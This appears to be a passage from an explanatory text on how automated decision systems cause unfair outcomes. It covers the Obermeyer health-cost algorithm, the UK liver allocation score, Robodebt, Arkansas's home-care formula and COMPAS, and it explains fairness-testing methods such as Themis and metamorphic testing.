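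A separate experiment gives a more realistic idea of that. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models, again without using race, that differed only in their target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
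|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its designers trained it to find, but the differences in performance were modest. The proportion of Black patients, however, nearly doubled from the first model to the third. This was the most important difference between the models, and someone who compared only their overall predictive performance could easily have missed it.

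The manufacturer had reasons for choosing cost. The care programmes are partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget might do better to predict avoidable costs. Using any of the three targets also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from the programme, which the experiment did not test.

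The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled people at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build on this work in a future version of the product.

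### Counting benefit over five years

Until 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients, mostly by urgency. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national ranking for many of the available livers. When a suitable liver arrives, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient and offers the liver to the one with the highest score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a difference between two estimates:

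score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

Five years is about 1,826 days. Neither estimate can exceed that number, however long the patient might live.

In a simplified example, a woman of 30 would live for 3 more years without a transplant and 40 with one. A man of 65 would live for 1 more year without a transplant and 12 with one. The transplant would give her 37 extra years and him 11. With a five-year limit, her benefit is 5 − 3 = 2 years and his is 5 − 1 = 4 years, so he gets the liver. The result depends on the limit:

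| Years counted | Benefit to the woman of 30 | Benefit to the man of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 | 11 |
| No limit | 37 | 11 |

She overtakes him only when the limit exceeds 14 years, so doubling it to ten would not be enough. When both patients would outlive the limit with a transplant, the first term of the score is the same for both. The ranking then depends entirely on who would die sooner without a transplant.

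Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Because expected survival varies so little, it hardly affects the ranking, and the score mostly measures how urgently people need a liver. The main argument for the new score had been that it would also take account of survival after the transplant.

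In 2024, researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill according to three standard measures of liver disease. Yet the median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger one. Nearly all of the difference came from the second term of the formula:

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
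|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even when their disease was too mild to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become extremely ill before an offer was likely. The researchers found no such priority by age in the systems used in the United States and in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. They cautioned that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the score's predictions inaccurate.

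Some of that inaccuracy could come from limits in the data, which the methods paper describes. Few patients are still on the list after two years, because most have received a transplant, died or left for other reasons. NHS Blood and Transplant therefore had little data for the later part of the five-year period, and its statisticians filled the gap with estimates that drew on other registries. The sickest patients also tended to receive livers first, so data from those who remained on the list overstated survival without a transplant. The statisticians adjusted the original model to allow for this. The estimates for the later years probably matter most for younger patients, since the model predicts that many of them would survive for more than two years.

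The designers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones. The limit is not a coding error, and whether it is a mistake depends on what the scheme is for. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that the group recommending the score had to look for a system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the time of registration. A short limit serves the first goal fairly well because it directs livers to people who would otherwise die soon, but it serves the second badly if someone who would gain 11 years from a liver receives one before someone who would gain 37.

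People can reasonably disagree about how to balance these goals. A doctor might want to save whoever is closest to death, especially if a younger patient can safely wait for another liver. Others might give young people extra weight because they have lived fewer years. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients found the age bias particularly unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people had more often developed it through habits such as drinking. The designers chose five years because of the data they had, but their choice affected all of these questions.

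A patient group had warned about the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It objected that counting only five years understated how much younger patients stood to gain, and that the model gave no extra weight to the years lost when a young person died. The problem became widely known only in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had learned of the score by accident. She asked the National Health Service to explain it and was repeatedly told that she would not understand. She then found a web app that calculated the score, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how strongly the score depended on age. Narayanan and colleagues note that the scheme's developers discussed the five-year limit in a 2024 paper without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

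Trivedi also exaggerated in telling the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and another 285 by other routes. But young people can still be at a disadvantage even if some of them get livers. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

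The scheme's defenders can argue that it reduced deaths by moving livers from patients who could wait to patients who could not. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared records from before and after the scheme was introduced. They found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Death rates also became more even across age groups, so the old system may have been failing older patients.

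The later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the period up to September 2025. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from switching to a national list, which could have helped very ill patients in regions with too few livers. If so, a national scheme with a different score might have saved as many people.

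NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score but kept the five-year limit. In its first three years, the score rarely directed livers to patients with cancer, because the program used separate models for patients with and without cancer. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raised their predicted survival on the waiting list. An update in October 2022 addressed this. In May 2023, the organisation also stopped the score for patients without cancer from depending on whether they were in hospital.

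A broader review followed. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to help decide whether the scheme should continue in its current form. In September 2025, patient groups used PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) to repeat the objection to the five-year limit and to ask that the score include quality of life on the waiting list, since some patients had described themselves as existing rather than living. The allocation policy that took effect that October still used the score, with age as an input. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* has since announced that the review is complete and that two named leaders will implement it.

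### Assuming that people earn evenly

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services began it as a pilot in 2015 and automated it the following year. The program compared the income people had reported while on benefits with tax office records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often showed only an annual total. If people did not supply payslips or other details, the program divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as what they had earned.

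Robodebt used the same arithmetic as the invented benefit program, which refused future payments, to demand money back, sometimes years later, from people who had reported their income correctly. Suppose a student earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Robodebt would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights, treat her as having concealed 1,000 dollars in every fortnight she received benefits, and calculate a debt.

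People with casual, seasonal or interrupted work were the most exposed. Before Robodebt, staff would often check a discrepancy with the employer. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find old payslips themselves, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission into the scheme later heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

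In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme relied on the false assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight, which the student's payslips disprove. Its policy was also unlawful, and either fault could have existed without the other.

The policy was to demand repayment based on the average alone. Under Australian social security law, people owe money only if the department has paid them more than they were entitled to, and a yearly average does not establish that. Even where someone's wages had been steady and the calculated debt was correct, the department needed better evidence before it could claim the money. If Parliament had changed the law to let the department treat averages as proof, Robodebt would have been lawful, but the student would still have received a bill based on income she never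 had.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated in this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, few other recipients learned of them. The practice ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. In 2020 it agreed to refund 721 million dollars.

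The health-care manufacturer checked the evidence and helped to look for a better target. The Australian government kept using averages for years despite legal advice, tribunal rulings and many complaints. By then, continuing to use them was a decision about whose losses mattered. The commission found that those responsible had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal and had given little thought to its effects on recipients. It also recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

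### Evidence from outside the code

A tester who compared any of these programs with its specification would have found little wrong. The health-care algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. The liver program subtracted one five-year estimate from another, as its designers intended, and Robodebt divided income by the correct number of fortnights.

Studying the inputs would not have been enough to identify the problem either. The health-care algorithm did not use race, yet it produced a racial disparity. The liver score does use age, but a score based on lifetime benefit would also need age, and would probably favour the young. Narayanan and colleagues observe that public information about the liver score emphasises its inputs, although the target variable often matters more for fairness. They consider removing age a poor remedy, though it might be easier to defend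 to non-experts. They suggest collecting better data, or adjusting the algorithm so that the ages of liver recipients match what society considers fair. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective and what the alternatives were.

The evidence of bias came from outside the software. Obermeyer and colleagues needed blood tests and diagnoses to show that patients with equal scores were not equally sick. With Robodebt, payslips were needed to show that the average was false, and a reading of the law to show that the debts were invalid. The liver score is a partial exception, because its definition includes the five-year limit, and a patient group objected to that limit before anyone had used the program. But the group also had to know that young people can live for decades after a transplant, which the definition does not mention.

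This evidence was easier to get in some cases than in others. Obermeyer and colleagues had an unusual combination of the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable and the patients' medical records. Sarah Meredith could test the liver score on her own case because a surgeon had built a calculator. Many Robodebt recipients had payslips that proved their debts wrong, but each saw only their own case and could easily have taken it for an isolated mistake.

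## Does fixing the error remove the bias?

Some systems, unlike the health-care algorithm, the liver score and Robodebt, combine technical errors with contestable rules. Correcting the errors but not the rules gives an idea of how much harm came from each. Arkansas's home-care formula had coding errors and also implemented a disputed policy. With COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts, the error was in the data journalists used to test it.

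### From answers to hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people to wash, dress and eat at home, so they can stay out of nursing homes. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to give. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programmes into one, called ARChoices. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula called Resource Utilization Groups now set the hours.

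Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan, began developing such formulas for nursing homes in the 1980s. Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman, in *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care*, describe how they adapted one to people living at home. In Arkansas, the calculation went roughly as follows:

1. The program looks for the highest of seven clinical categories that the person qualifies for. The categories are in order of how much care people in them typically use. A person on a ventilator may qualify for "extensive services", for example, and one with cerebral palsy for "clinically complex". Those who fit nowhere else go into "reduced physical functions".
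2. Within most categories, the program assigns a group according to how much help the person needs with eating, using the toilet, moving in bed and getting in and out of it. For some of the more independent people, it also considers tasks such as preparing meals and managing medicines. Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017) lists 23 groups in all, the same number that Arkansas used.
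3. The program looks up the group in a table, which gives everyone in it the same number of hours.

Researchers designed the first two steps, which show how much care one group tends to use relative to another. The state filled in the numbers in the table. According to *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients by the non-profit law firm Legal Aid of Arkansas, the state's Department of Human Services admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

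Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours of help a week, the most her old programme allowed. In 2016 the formula gave her 32, although her condition had not improved. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a report for the news site The Verge, Lecher (2018) found that only about 60 of the items in the assessment affected the result. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a few items meant losing dozens of hours of help a month.

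A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said a substantial share of the others had gained, but they published nothing on the size of the gains or losses. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid in the first year or so had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. People with large losses are more likely to look for a lawyer, so these figures probably overstate the typical cut.

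### Two faults in the software

Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The new system cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid sued on her behalf in federal court, and at the trial in October 2016 its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work out her group from her assessment. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* reports that Fries placed her in a different group than the software had, and that the software's category was too mild. The state's lawyer told the court there had been a mistake and the state would restore her hours.

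Lecher traced the mistake to the company that ran the software, the Center for Information Management, which had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Its president said that as far as the company knew, it had been doing this correctly, and New York used the same version. Fries later estimated in a report to the state that the omission had made about 19% of all recipients worse off, but he would not call it an error. He considered the choice between the two versions very marginal, although he wrote in the report that the one that counted diabetes was a slightly better match for Arkansas.

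Whether this was a technical error depends on which version the state had specified. Its lawyer's admission suggests it had meant to use the one that counted diabetes. But if officials had read Fries's report and decided to keep the other version, as New York had, the same code would have been carrying out a policy from then on. They may have done so. In December 2017, more than a year after the trial, an official said he believed the software still did not count diabetes.

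The other fault is easier to classify. The company had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours. Its president called this "an error on our part". In emails that Lecher saw, state officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to the missing hours. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software problem that the department itself had not noticed. One official eventually wrote that compensating people felt like the right thing to do.

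De Liban also kept a list of results he thought absurd. In one case, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. The answer was true in a sense, and the code handled it correctly. The problem was the assumption that someone without foot problems needs less help. A nurse deciding the hours herself would not have applied that assumption to an amputee. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could move someone into a group with fewer hours, but Fries denied this.

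### The cuts that the faults do not explain

If 47% of recipients lost hours and the missing diabetes items hurt 19%, at least 28% of recipients, or about 2,400 people, lost hours for some other reason. The cerebral palsy error accounts for hundreds of them. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different reviews, but well over a thousand people seem to have lost hours because the formula and the state's table worked as intended.

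The table limited the hours available to people with the greatest needs. *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018) reports that most recipients could get no more than 40 hours a week unless they met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine. Under the old programmes, the maximum had been 48 hours for elderly people and 56 for younger people.

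Giving everyone in a group the same hours would matter less if their needs were nearly the same. Bjorkgren and colleagues tested their version on 804 people in Michigan and found that the groups explained 33.7% of the variation in the cost of care, counting unpaid help from relatives at half the wage of a home health aide. For paid care alone, which Arkansas was using the groups to allocate, the figure was 26.3%, and it fell to 7% without the groups defined by how much therapy people already received. The study measured the care people got, which can differ from what they needed, and the groups explained more of the variation in later assessments of the same people. Even so, the results suggest that needs vary widely within a group. Fries had advised leaving people some room to adjust the formula's results and introducing cuts gradually, but he said that Arkansas officials did not listen.

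The study also found that relatives and friends provided about 30 hours of unpaid care a week, compared with roughly four hours of paid care. A formula has to treat this unpaid work either as a substitute for paid care or as something separate. Bjorkgren and colleagues called that choice "more a political than a scientific issue".

The people who lost hours under the corrected formula were mostly objecting to the amounts in the table, and perhaps to the size of the budget behind them. A formula can divide a small budget as consistently as a large one. There are still reasonable arguments for using a formula. The state said that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this. Fries pointed out that one could always argue for giving everyone more care, and that a formula helps officials divide what they have.

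Facts could settle some of that objection. The programme's stated purpose is to keep people out of institutions, and the state estimated that a recipient cost about $18,000 a year in total, compared with $50,000 for someone in a nursing home. If the cuts forced many people into nursing homes, the table was a mistake even by the state's standards. If people stayed at home but went without baths and trips to church, the dispute is about what the state owes them. The department did not regularly track how many people were losing hours, let alone what happened to them afterwards.

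### What the courts ruled on

The federal judge decided mainly whether the state had adequately explained why it cut Jacobs's hours. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled in November 2016 that the state had given her inadequate notice of its reasons, but rejected her other main claim, that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. Earlier that year, the judge had protected her hours while the case continued but had declined to stop the state from using its assessment tool. After the ruling, the state began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and kept using the formula.

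Seven other recipients sued in a state court in January 2017. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by 43% on average, but their legal argument was about how the state had adopted it. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen agreed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he found that its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, and he barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department tried an emergency rule, which Griffen suspended, and then adopted a new rule that took effect in October 2018. Griffen accepted that the new rule followed the correct procedure and lifted the ban. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* (2019), the Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the state's appeal because nothing was left to decide.

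No court in these cases ruled on how many hours a person in Jacobs's condition should get. The state also could not return to the old method. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal Medicaid official told the state that the federal agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

By 2019 the state had replaced the formula. Nurses from the company Optum now assessed people with a different computerised tool, and the state limited care through budget levels and its Task and Hour Standards, a written method for calculating the hours needed for each daily task. Complaints continued, and De Liban (2019) wrote in *ARChoices Update* that more than 85 people had called Legal Aid in nine months, most because the state was ending their care altogether. They often qualified again when reassessed, so some of these decisions were probably mistakes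 in applying the rules. He added that the department was still not consistently recording how many people gained or lost hours.

Three people who lost some or all of their care under the new system also sued. Their case was about procedure too, because the state had cut their care while their appeals were pending. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, and agreed that care would normally continue during an appeal.

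### An error in the test of COMPAS

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. They looked up whether people who had received a score after an arrest in 2013 or 2014 were arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

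| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Of those not arrested again, share with a score of 5 or more (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those arrested again, share with a score below 5 (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those with a score of 5 or more, share arrested again (positive predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

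ProPublica concluded from the false positive and false negative rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as White ones to have a high score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, used the same data to reply that one should start from the score and check how many defendants were arrested again. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, 37% of the Black ones and 41% of the White ones were not arrested again, so a high score indicated about the same risk of rearrest for both groups.

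Three years later, an economist checked the dates on which defendants had been scored and found that ProPublica had built its data incorrectly (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). ProPublica had collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had been scored by about 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored later who had not been arrested again, but it kept those who had. For example, if two people were scored in October 2014 and only one was ever arrested again, that December, ProPublica kept that person and dropped the other.

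ProPublica had therefore kept 998 reoffenders it should have dropped, which left the data with 40% more reoffenders than it should have contained. Without them, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica had selected people this way on purpose, which would be a mistake in reasoning, or had made a slip in processing the data. Many researchers had used the files to test ideas about fairness, apparently without noticing the problem.

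The correction barely changed ProPublica's main finding. All 998 people removed had reoffended, and the false positive rate is calculated only from people who have not, so the rates of 44.9% and 23.5% stay the same. The false negative rate barely changes, because it is a proportion of reoffenders, and those removed had scores similar to those who remained. The positive predictive value does change, because the correction removes many people who were correctly flagged and none who were wrongly flagged. ProPublica had reported that 61% of all defendants with a score of 5 or more were arrested again. If the overall false negative rate stays at 37%, the corrected figure is about 52%. That difference is important to a judge deciding how far to trust a high score, but it does not show which side was right about racial bias.

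### Why the two sides could both be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, had already shown that the disagreement did not depend on an error in the data. The proof takes a few lines. In a group of *N* people, let *p* be the base rate, the proportion who reoffend. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value. There are *pN* reoffenders, and the score correctly flags

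TP = *pN* × (1 − FNR)

of them. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, or TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of people flagged wrongly. Rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is (1 − *p*)*N*. Substituting the first two lines into this gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

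Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend. In both groups, the score misses 40% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and 200 people who don't reoffend. In group B, it flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and 80 people who don't reoffend.

Group A: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

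Group B: FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B, even though 60% of high scorers in each group reoffend. Raising the false positive rate in group B to 40%, to match group A, would mean flagging 320 people who would not reoffend instead of 80. Only 120 of the 440 people flagged there would then reoffend, or 27%, compared with 60% in group A. Lowering the rate in group A to 10%, to match group B, would allow only 50 false positives. To keep the predictive value at 60%, the score could then correctly flag only 75 of the 500 reoffenders and would miss 85% of them.

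When base rates differ, a score that produces any false positives cannot have equal predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups, unless it flags no reoffenders. Other researchers proved similar results at about the same time. The conflict affects other fairness metrics and other kinds of software, including hiring tools.

Chouldechova used ProPublica's files, so the paper's base rates of 51% and 39% are presumably too high. The identity still holds because it is true of any set of counts. Correct data can change the size of the conflict, but can remove it only if the base rates turn out to be equal.

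Someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters, and the answer may depend on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a policy in which people with high scores get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. If those penalties were three years and one year, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would on average serve (3 − 1) × (0.449 − 0.235) = 0.43 years, or about five months, longer than their White counterparts. A defendant might reasonably think this unfair even if the score is equally reliable for both groups. If a high score led to extra help instead of punishment, a false positive would do much less harm.

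The identity doesn't make a gap this large inevitable, because a more accurate score would shrink it. If 90% of the people flagged in groups A and B reoffended, and the score still missed 40% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 6.7% and 1.7% instead of 40% and 10%. The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica counted arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people than White people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Fixing the follow-up period would not correct that, because even complete and accurate arrest records could be a poor measure of who commits crimes.

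### What to infer from a repair

Fixing the code without changing the policy can separate the effect of the error from the effect of the policy. Suppose a nurse had allotted a man 50 hours of care a week, the faulty software allotted him 30, and the corrected software allots him 44. The error accounts for 14 of the 20 hours he lost, and the new policy accounts for the other six. If Arkansas had kept everyone's answers and earlier hours, it could have made this comparison for the whole programme by running the corrected formula on the old assessments. The comparison would not show that 50 hours was the right amount, because the nurse may have been too generous.

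If hours are still missing after an error is fixed, the cause may be another error rather than policy. In Arkansas, the error in how the software handled cerebral palsy seems to have come to light only after the trial exposed the one involving diabetes. Anyone who had then attributed all the remaining cuts to policy would have been wrong about hundreds of people. The COMPAS dispute is unusual because the identity can explain why the two sides disagreed without any further error.

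Sometimes a repair removes the whole harm, as correcting the apprenticeship program's cutoff would for refugees who score exactly twelve. In other cases it removes most of the harm. Fries's report noted that restoring the version that counted diabetes would raise the plaintiffs' hours nearly to their previous levels, so most of Jacobs's loss came from the software and not from the state's table.

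Dobbs's case is less clear. The state restored her hours after the federal ruling, cut them again when it brought the formula back, and quietly reinstated them while she was appealing, around the time the cerebral palsy fault became known. De Liban suspected that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. When Lecher visited her, she was waiting for another assessment and was almost certain to lose hours again, though nobody could tell her how many.

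## What can automated tests find on their own?

The error in Ethel Jacobs's assessment came to light because Brant Fries worked out her category by hand and got a different answer from the software. A computer can run a program on thousands of invented cases in a few minutes, but this is of little use without a test oracle, which is a way to tell which outputs are wrong. In the courtroom, Fries was the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as the challenge of distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each result.

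Some faults, such as crashes, hardly need an oracle, because a crash is almost always a fault, whatever the program is for. To find the coding error that lost Ben his interview, a tester can code the written rule a second time and look for applicants for whom the two programs give different results. Ana's case has no such reference, because she disputes the written rule itself. Automated tests can still compare a program's decisions with each other, or check them against a norm from a source that people already accept, such as a statute.

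### Changing one characteristic at a time

An early tool for comparing decisions was Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built to measure whether a characteristic such as race or sex affects what a program decides. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies the program, a list of its inputs and their permitted values, the characteristics to test, a confidence level and a margin of error.
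2. Themis generates a random input and records the program's decision.
3. It changes only the chosen characteristics, runs the program again and checks whether the decision is the same.
4. It repeats this with new inputs until the estimate is precise enough.

The result is the causal discrimination score, the share of inputs for which changing those characteristics changes the decision. Themis stops when

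*z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *r*) < *ε*

where *r* is the number of inputs tried, *p* the share of them with a changed decision, *ε* the margin of error, and *z* a constant that depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%). If the decision changes for 10% of inputs and the margin is five percentage points, about 240 inputs are enough, even for a program that accepts billions. Nobody has to know the right decision for any of them.

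Suppose the apprenticeship form records an applicant's sex, years of work (five, six, seven or eight), and whether there was a long gap. That allows 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 different applications. Suppose also that someone has altered the program to give men one extra point. The extra point changes the decision only for applicants with eight years of work and a long gap, where a woman gets 11 points and a man gets 12. Changing the applicant's sex therefore changes the decision for 2 of the 16 applications, so the score is 12.5%.

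Without the extra point, changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision, so the score is zero, but the program still rejects Ana. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all with eight years of work, and 5 of the men and 40 of the women have long gaps. The program selects 95% of the men and 60% of the women for interviews. Themis misses this difference because it changes the sex on an application but not the gap, which is the proxy.

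Themis can also compare selection rates between groups, but it would show no difference here on randomly generated applications. Random generation makes long gaps equally common among men and women, so the program selects 3 of the 8 possible applications from each group. The difference appears only if the user supplies a realistic set of applicants. Galhotra and colleagues recognised this problem and gave the example of a lender that ignores age but considers income and savings, which tend to be higher among older people.

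In 2016, the software Amazon used to decide where to offer free same-day delivery excluded minority neighbourhoods, although it did not explicitly consider race. Galhotra and colleagues write that Themis could have detected this before the launch. But a test that changed only race would not have revealed the problem, so Amazon would have had to think of it first and supply data on real neighbourhoods and their residents.

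A user who does not know what to look for can ask Themis to search all the characteristics. On the original apprenticeship program, it would give a score of 75% for career gaps, 50% for years of work and zero for sex. The higher score for gaps does not mean that penalising them is more questionable than rewarding experience. Galhotra and colleagues say that discrimination in their sense "is not necessarily bad", since a program for recognising cats ought to treat cats and dogs differently.

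The method found problems that a comparison of groups had missed. Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight decision systems, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One of these 12 predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and was designed to prevent discrimination by sex. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing a person's sex changed the prediction in 11.27% of cases. Some people gained from the change and others lost, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The system was not designed to prevent discrimination by race, and changing a person's race changed the prediction in 38.4% of cases.

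### Changing what depends on the characteristic

A tester can catch a proxy by changing it along with the protected characteristic. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), describes a standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to a different group and everything that depends on group membership had changed too. In Ana's case, the tester asks whether she would have had the gap if she had been a man. If she probably would not, the tester also removes the gap. Her score then rises from 11 to 16 and the program offers an interview, so the test now detects the bias.

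The program's code can't show that gaps in women's work histories often come from looking after children. Someone has to supply that link or infer it from data using further assumptions. It may also be unclear how much else to change when a test changes a woman to a man. A man with the same newborn might have stayed at home for two months or fourteen, and he might have chosen a different career.

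*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the usual approach as a search for pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and receive different decisions. This search is more efficient than random generation, but it makes the same comparison as Themis. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) also changes the protected attribute and, for some programs, updates the attributes that depend on it. This avoids some impossible test cases, such as a patient whose record changes from female to male but still shows a pregnancy.

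Tests can also look for proxies directly. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a method for finding features, such as postcodes, surnames and occupations, that are strongly related to demographic information, and for adjusting the inputs to weaken that relationship. Given applicants' records and their sex, such a search could show that career gaps are a proxy for sex even if nobody suspected it. Simple measures can miss a link that holds for only part of a group, for example if career gaps indicate sex only among people in their thirties.

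The employer would still have to decide what to do about the proxy. Nearly everything on a job application is related to age, sex or class to some degree, and some of it is also relevant to the job. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* reports that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and somebody has to decide which list each variable goes on.

### Relations in place of right answers

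Changing an applicant's sex and expecting the same decision is a special case of metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that the tester asks how an output should change when the input changes, rather than what the output should be. For example, nobody knows how many results a search engine should return for "violin", but it should not return more for "violin repair". Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and a tester can apply it to millions of cases.

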